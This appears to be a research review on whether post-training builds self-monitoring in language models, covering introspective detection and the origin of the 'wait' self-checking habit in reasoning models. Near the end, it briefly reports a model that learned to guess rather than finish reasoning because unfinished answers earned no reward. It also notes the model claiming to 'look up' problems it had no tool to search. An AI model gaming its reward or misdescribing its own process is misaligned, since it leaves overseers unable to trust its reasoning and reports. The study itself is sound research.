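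Post-training can also change how a model uses what it represents when it makes other kinds of judgement. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether models can judge whether negated statements are true. Probes could read the truth from every model's activations almost perfectly, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers until after post-training. When models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, post-training made their answers worse on average, even though the activations still contained the information. In the two models with a released version from each stage, the decline came during supervised fine-tuning. So a gap between what a base model represents and its answers isn't specific to introspection, and post-training doesn't always close it.

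The sensitivity seems to predate post-training, while reliable reporting seems to emerge during it. How much of the mechanism connecting the two DPO had to build is still unclear. Training the constant vector on the base model would be a good test. If the vector gave the base model accurate reports, most of the mechanism must already have been there. If it failed while DPO succeeded, that would support the claim that post-training builds the mechanism.

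### Robust to the data, dependent on the objective

Starting from the same OLMo checkpoint and using the same 5,000 pairs, contrastive training produced detection but imitation didn't. Detection is therefore contingent on the training objective and a suitable value of *β*, but not on any particular subject in the preference data.

The evidence for that robustness is limited because all eight domains come from one public dataset, so they share whatever method its makers used to produce preferred and rejected answers. Every run also started from the same pretraining, which included human writing about minds and thoughts, so changing the domain of 5,000 preference pairs can't show whether a model trained without that writing would learn to report anything.

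The dependence on the objective has been tested in two families, OLMo and Gemma, but nearly all the evidence comes from OLMo. In Gemma, DPO recovered only about an eighth of the assistant's score. Zou and colleagues studied the mechanism in Qwen and Llama, but only in finished assistants, so their results don't show when it appeared during training. Fornasiere and colleagues used the same OLMo versions and found that a different kind of detection began one stage earlier. None of these later studies repeated the retraining on another family.

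Reinforcement learning is the most important method still to test separately. It also makes some answers more likely and others less likely, so it might have the same effect as DPO, but in OLMo it came after DPO had already produced detection. If any training that compares good answers with bad ones is enough, detection should be common among assistants because such training is common, though it would still be a by-product of how people choose to train them.

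Researchers could pretrain several model families on different text, then train one copy of each model contrastively and another by imitation, using the same preference pairs. This would show whether the training objective has this effect across models with different pretraining.

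## Do reasoning models invent the habit of checking their work or inherit it?

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait", and recheck a step. This is the most visible kind of self-monitoring in current language models. Unlike detecting an injected concept, it doesn't require a model to have access to its own hidden states.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that the habit of checking work had emerged by itself. The company applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. It also began to reconsider its steps, although it was not specifically rewarded for doing so. Partway through an algebra problem, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait.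 Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again.

DeepSeek counted ten words that often accompany reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that their use rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and became common only after about 8,000 of the 10,400 training steps.

These counts may exaggerate the change. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, point out that the counts are totals rather than rates, and R1-Zero's answers got much longer during training. The list also includes "but" and "however", which often have nothing to do with checking. Length is a less convincing explanation for "wait", which was almost absent at first, but DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, around the time the word's use rose sharply.

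A bigger problem with calling the habit an invention is that models may already have it before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model had already been trained on a large amount of written-out reasoning, as well as web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a finding that self-reflection can appear at "epoch 0", before reinforcement learning has had any effect.

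### How a reward can spread a habit

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and the training method compared them with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantage is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

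If "wait" appears once each in three right answers and three wrong ones, it gets a total push of 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +3.5, whether or not it helped. If it appears in none of the 16 answers, it gets no direct push.

Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore selects among things the model already writes at least occasionally. Even a very rare habit can spread, though. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers, so a habit that appeared in one answer in 10,000 would have turned up roughly 500 times even if it never became more common. Whether reasoning models invent or inherit the habit of checking their work therefore depends largely on how often base models do it.

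### Planted errors during pretraining

Essential AI (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, looked for checking in 40 intermediate versions of the OLMo-2 models, which have 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters. None of these versions had gone through reinforcement learning. The main test worked as follows:

1. Take a problem with a correct worked solution from one of six sets, which cover mathematics, code, logic and trivia.
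2. Introduce small errors, so that the solution leads to a wrong answer.
3. Show the model the problem and the faulty solution, followed by the word "Wait,".
4. See whether the model still reaches the right answer.

In 231 of the 240 combinations of model version and problem set, the model recovered from at least one faulty solution. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. After only 38 billion tokens, about 1% of its pretraining, the 7B model completed one "Wait," with the objection that 42.6 is not a whole number.

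Correcting their own errors was harder for the models. Essential AI tested this only on problems that every version of a given size had failed. The models corrected at least one of their own answers in 154 of 240 combinations.

The altered version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has 9,070 faulty solutions, so one success is a very low bar. Essential AI also counts any right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions an error, but a model could reach the right answer by ignoring the faulty solution and starting again. The rate at which models explicitly pointed out an error is better evidence, and it also rose with pretraining in all six sets.

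The word "Wait," gave the models a strong hint, so Essential AI also tried the test without it, and with the much stronger hint "Wait, I made a mistake". Without a hint, models still recovered more often as pretraining went on, but mostly without mentioning the error. With "Wait," alone, accuracy was close to a mixture of the two extremes:

accuracy = *e* × (accuracy when told of a mistake) + (1 − *e*) × (accuracy with no hint and no mention of an error)

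Here *e* is the share of problems on which the model goes on to point out an error. If *e* is 40%, and the model gets 60% of those problems and 20% of the rest right, it gets 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20%, or 36%, of all the problems right.

Pretraining therefore gives models some ability to find an error when prompted to look, but not necessarily the habit of looking. Kou and colleagues found that the OLMo-2 7B base model writes "wait" on its own only 0.16 times per thousand tokens, and that the models trained from it never do.

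### Why Qwen improved and Llama didn't

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether a base model's existing habits affect what it gains from reinforcement learning. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

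Qwen and Llama both started out poor at the game, but after identical training Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already verified results and backtracked from failed attempts much more often than Llama. Llama showed little of either behaviour before or during training.

That comparison alone could reflect any difference between the two models, so Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's habits before training. They first fine-tuned it on example solutions containing backtracking and other strategies, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then improved as much as Qwen or more. Several controls narrow down the reason:

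- Examples with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at about 30% to 35%. Longer answers were not enough.
- Examples that showed the same strategies but reached wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones. Llama needed the habits, not the solutions.
- Further pretraining on web mathematics, filtered to contain more of these behaviours, also let Llama match Qwen. The habits didn't have to come from examples of Countdown.

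When the examples showed all four strategies studied, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. So reinforcement learning strengthened checking when it was already present, but produced little of it in unprimed Llama.

This is good evidence that a model's starting habits matter, because the researchers changed them directly and measured the effect on the score. But the evidence comes from two small models, one game and only 250 training steps. Llama might have started to check its work in a run as long as R1-Zero's.

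### Where does "wait" come from?

In October 2026, Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. They had each model solve problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, and counted how often it wrote the word per thousand tokens. They treated a rate below 0.05, or one use in 20,000 tokens, as near absence.

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median rate per thousand tokens |
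|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Post-training of a base model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 zero-RL runs started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 families. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 runs the models still almost never wrote "wait". In the most striking case, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B rose from 10.8% to 91.4% while using the word four times in 2.4 million tokens. Some of that gain probably came from learning the answer format, since the base model scored low partly because of the prompt template. But the pattern also held in the researchers' own run on a 7B model, which rose from 16.9% to 76.0% and never used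 the word at the end of training.

Reasoning traces had the opposite effect. When base models that didn't use the word were fine-tuned on these traces, 13 of the 14 resulting models adopted it. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, tends to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Kou and colleagues take this as a sign that models pick up whichever words their traces use.

In OLMo 3, the word's rate rose from 0.04 per thousand tokens after pretraining to 4.03 after mid-training, before any reinforcement learning. The thinking traces in the mid-training data may have caused the rise, but nobody has tested this by repeating the stage without them.

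Once a model uses the word, whether reinforcement learning makes it more frequent depends on the recipe. The public zero-RL run on OLMo 3 raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. The researchers trained the same base model for 400 steps with a different recipe, and the rate didn't rise.

In another experiment, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 solutions whose sentences began with "Wait,". The model then wrote "wait" 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6% and it no longer used the word. Limits on answer length didn't explain this, because the word also disappeared in a run with a much higher limit. The reward therefore doesn't always favour "wait", even when a model starts out using it often.

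In one zero-RL run, the model did learn to use the word "wait." The base model behind General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B used it once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model used it 0.29 times per thousand tokens, more than a hundred times as often. Most uses were real self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The increase held up under other sampling settings, though the rate was as low as 0.14 per thousand tokens.

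Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in this base model, because one stage of its pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data. The model's single recorded use of the word fits that explanation, since a reward can spread a word that appears only occasionally. But the outcome isn't reliable. The same recipe left the word below the threshold in a 14B model from the same family. In the researchers' own run on the 4B base model, the word's use rose to 0.08 and then fell back to 0.03.

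### Does "wait" signal an error?

A model could learn to write "wait" as a mannerism, without detecting an error. To test for this, Kou and colleagues took partial solutions with no errors and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions, without supplying the word "wait" as Essential AI had, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" or a similar expression within two sentences.

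From the hit rate (alarms after an error) and the false alarm rate (alarms after a correct solution), the researchers calculated two numbers:

sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

criterion *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means the alarm distinguishes errors from correct steps better. A lower *c* means it goes off more readily for both.

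For "wait" alone, the public zero-RL run on OLMo 3 had these effects:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity *d*′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion *c* | 0.46 | 0.01 |

If the model had only become more likely to say "wait", with its sensitivity fixed at 0.77, a hit rate of 73.7% would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 45%. The actual false-alarm rate was 25.4%, so the model also became better at detecting errors. For all expressions like this combined, sensitivity rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and the criterion fell from 0.11 to −0.24.

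Kou and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that the word would lose its connection to errors through overuse. Their result is better evidence of self-monitoring than any word count. The alarm already worked to some extent in the base model, and reinforcement learning made it considerably more sensitive. This may be partly because the model got better at arithmetic, since its accuracy on the problems rose from about 52% to 85%. The test also covers only planted arithmetic errors in a single training run. In two OLMo models that were first fine-tuned on traces, reinforcement learning changed the alarm much less.

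The extra readiness also produced some pointless checks. In one solution, the trained model used "wait" 36 times, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

### Checking without the word

The 17 runs without "wait" are strong evidence that zero-RL rarely introduces the word, but much weaker evidence that it rarely introduces checking. A model can check its work by substituting its answer back into an equation, or by solving the problem a second way, without saying that it has doubts. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the word and not the behaviour.

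Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-3B verified its work and backtracked before any reinforcement learning, while Kou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models almost never wrote "wait". The tasks were different, but the two results are easy to reconcile if Qwen2.5 models use words other than "wait" when they check their work.

A model can also stop putting its checks into words during training. Early on, Qwen would write that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found one that worked. Counting expressions of doubt would have suggested that the model was checking less, even though it was still comparing each result with the target.

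Kou and colleagues looked for other expressions in their runs on Qwen2.5-Math, but "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" didn't take the place of "wait". Nearly all the remaining sentence openers on their list were "however", which can introduce a correction but often doesn't.

Researchers could instead use another language model to label the checks, but those labels can be badly wrong. Kou and colleagues compared two such models with human experts on 60 sentences from the OLMo 3 run. According to the experts, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. One model's labels closely matched the experts', but the other's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but the human labels suggest that real revision increased, not just the number of times the model wrote "wait".

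Both earlier studies also used a language model to label behaviour. Essential AI compared its labels with human ones and found that the labelling model missed many cases of reflection but was rarely wrong about the ones it labelled. Gandhi and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on labels, because it is about how often the models won the game.

Researchers could settle the matter by planting errors in solutions and scoring the final answer instead of the wording. They could give the same faulty solutions, without hinting at the errors, to a base model that doesn't write "wait" and to the model trained from it with zero-RL. If the trained model recovered much more often, and its advantage was larger than its general improvement on the same problems without errors, it would have learned to check silently or in words other than "wait".

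### Zero-RL with a trillion parameters

The runs Kou and colleagues examined used models of up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models might develop checking more easily. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter base model and found that it learned to re-examine its assumptions, compare methods and substitute results back into the problem. Their 104-billion-parameter model needed a specially designed reward to do this.

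The difference between the two models suggests that scale matters. But Tang and colleagues give examples of self-verification and do not count how often it occurs before and after training. Without a count for the base model, we cannot tell whether reinforcement learning created the habit or made it more common.

Tang and colleagues do present evidence that the model gained new abilities early in training. They found that the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts at a problem rose before levelling off. However, this can happen without the model gaining a new ability. If each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success, at least one of 1,024 will succeed about 40% of the time. Raising that chance to 0.5% makes at least one success almost certain. The researchers themselves describe the early phase as unlocking abilities that were dormant after pretraining, and say that reinforcement learning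 can't go beyond what pretraining supplied.

The style of the model's reasoning also suggests inheritance. It wrote that it might be having a "brain fart", decided to "wing it", and praised its own ideas. A reward for correct mathematics does not explain this language, which Tang and colleagues attribute to internet forums and other human writing in the pretraining data.

Some of the checks may be imitation too. In the main example of self-verification, the model calculates how much liquid is in a partly filled tank and compares the result with one from another method, which is a real check. But it also writes that it is "looking up similar problems", although the training included no search tool. The formula it produces is correct, so it probably recalled the formula and described this as a person would describe consulting a book.

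The same training also encouraged a much less useful habit. When the model seemed to be running out of space, it stopped reasoning and guessed, because an unfinished answer received no reward.

### Why similar models aren't independent evidence

Many models from different companies now check their work in much the same style. Several of them learned the habit from the same source, so the similarity is weaker evidence of convergence than it would be if each had developed the habit separately.

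DeepSeek changed R1-Zero's reasoning style for its main model, R1. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational first person, and a language model rewrote more, using their versions as a guide. DeepSeek wanted these examples to include reflection and verification, and says that R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects the company's own engineering. It then fine-tuned six models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples.

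Qwen2.5-32B almost never writes "wait", but the version trained on R1's examples uses it 3.25 times per thousand tokens, and the corresponding 8B Llama model uses it about 4.8 times. Qwen and Llama come from different companies and were pretrained separately, but this shared habit isn't evidence that either would have developed it alone, because both learned it from R1's examples. For the same reason, it isn't Gouldian repetition, in which related lineages evolve a trait again using shared machinery.

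The words that models use to introduce a check are clearer evidence of copying than the checking itself. Checking is useful for many problems, so separate models might well develop it independently. But a model could introduce a check with "wait", "hold on" or nothing at all, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these. When many models use the same arbitrary word, shared training data is a better explanation than a shared problem.

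A model can also copy the habit before anyone deliberately fine-tunes it. Some companies' pretraining and mid-training data now includes reasoning traces, and the web contains text written by other models. Kou and colleagues found that all four Qwen3.5 base models they tested already write "wait", as do the base versions of MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B. Zero-RL from these models can show how a reward affects the habit, but not whether the habit would have appeared without the inherited examples.
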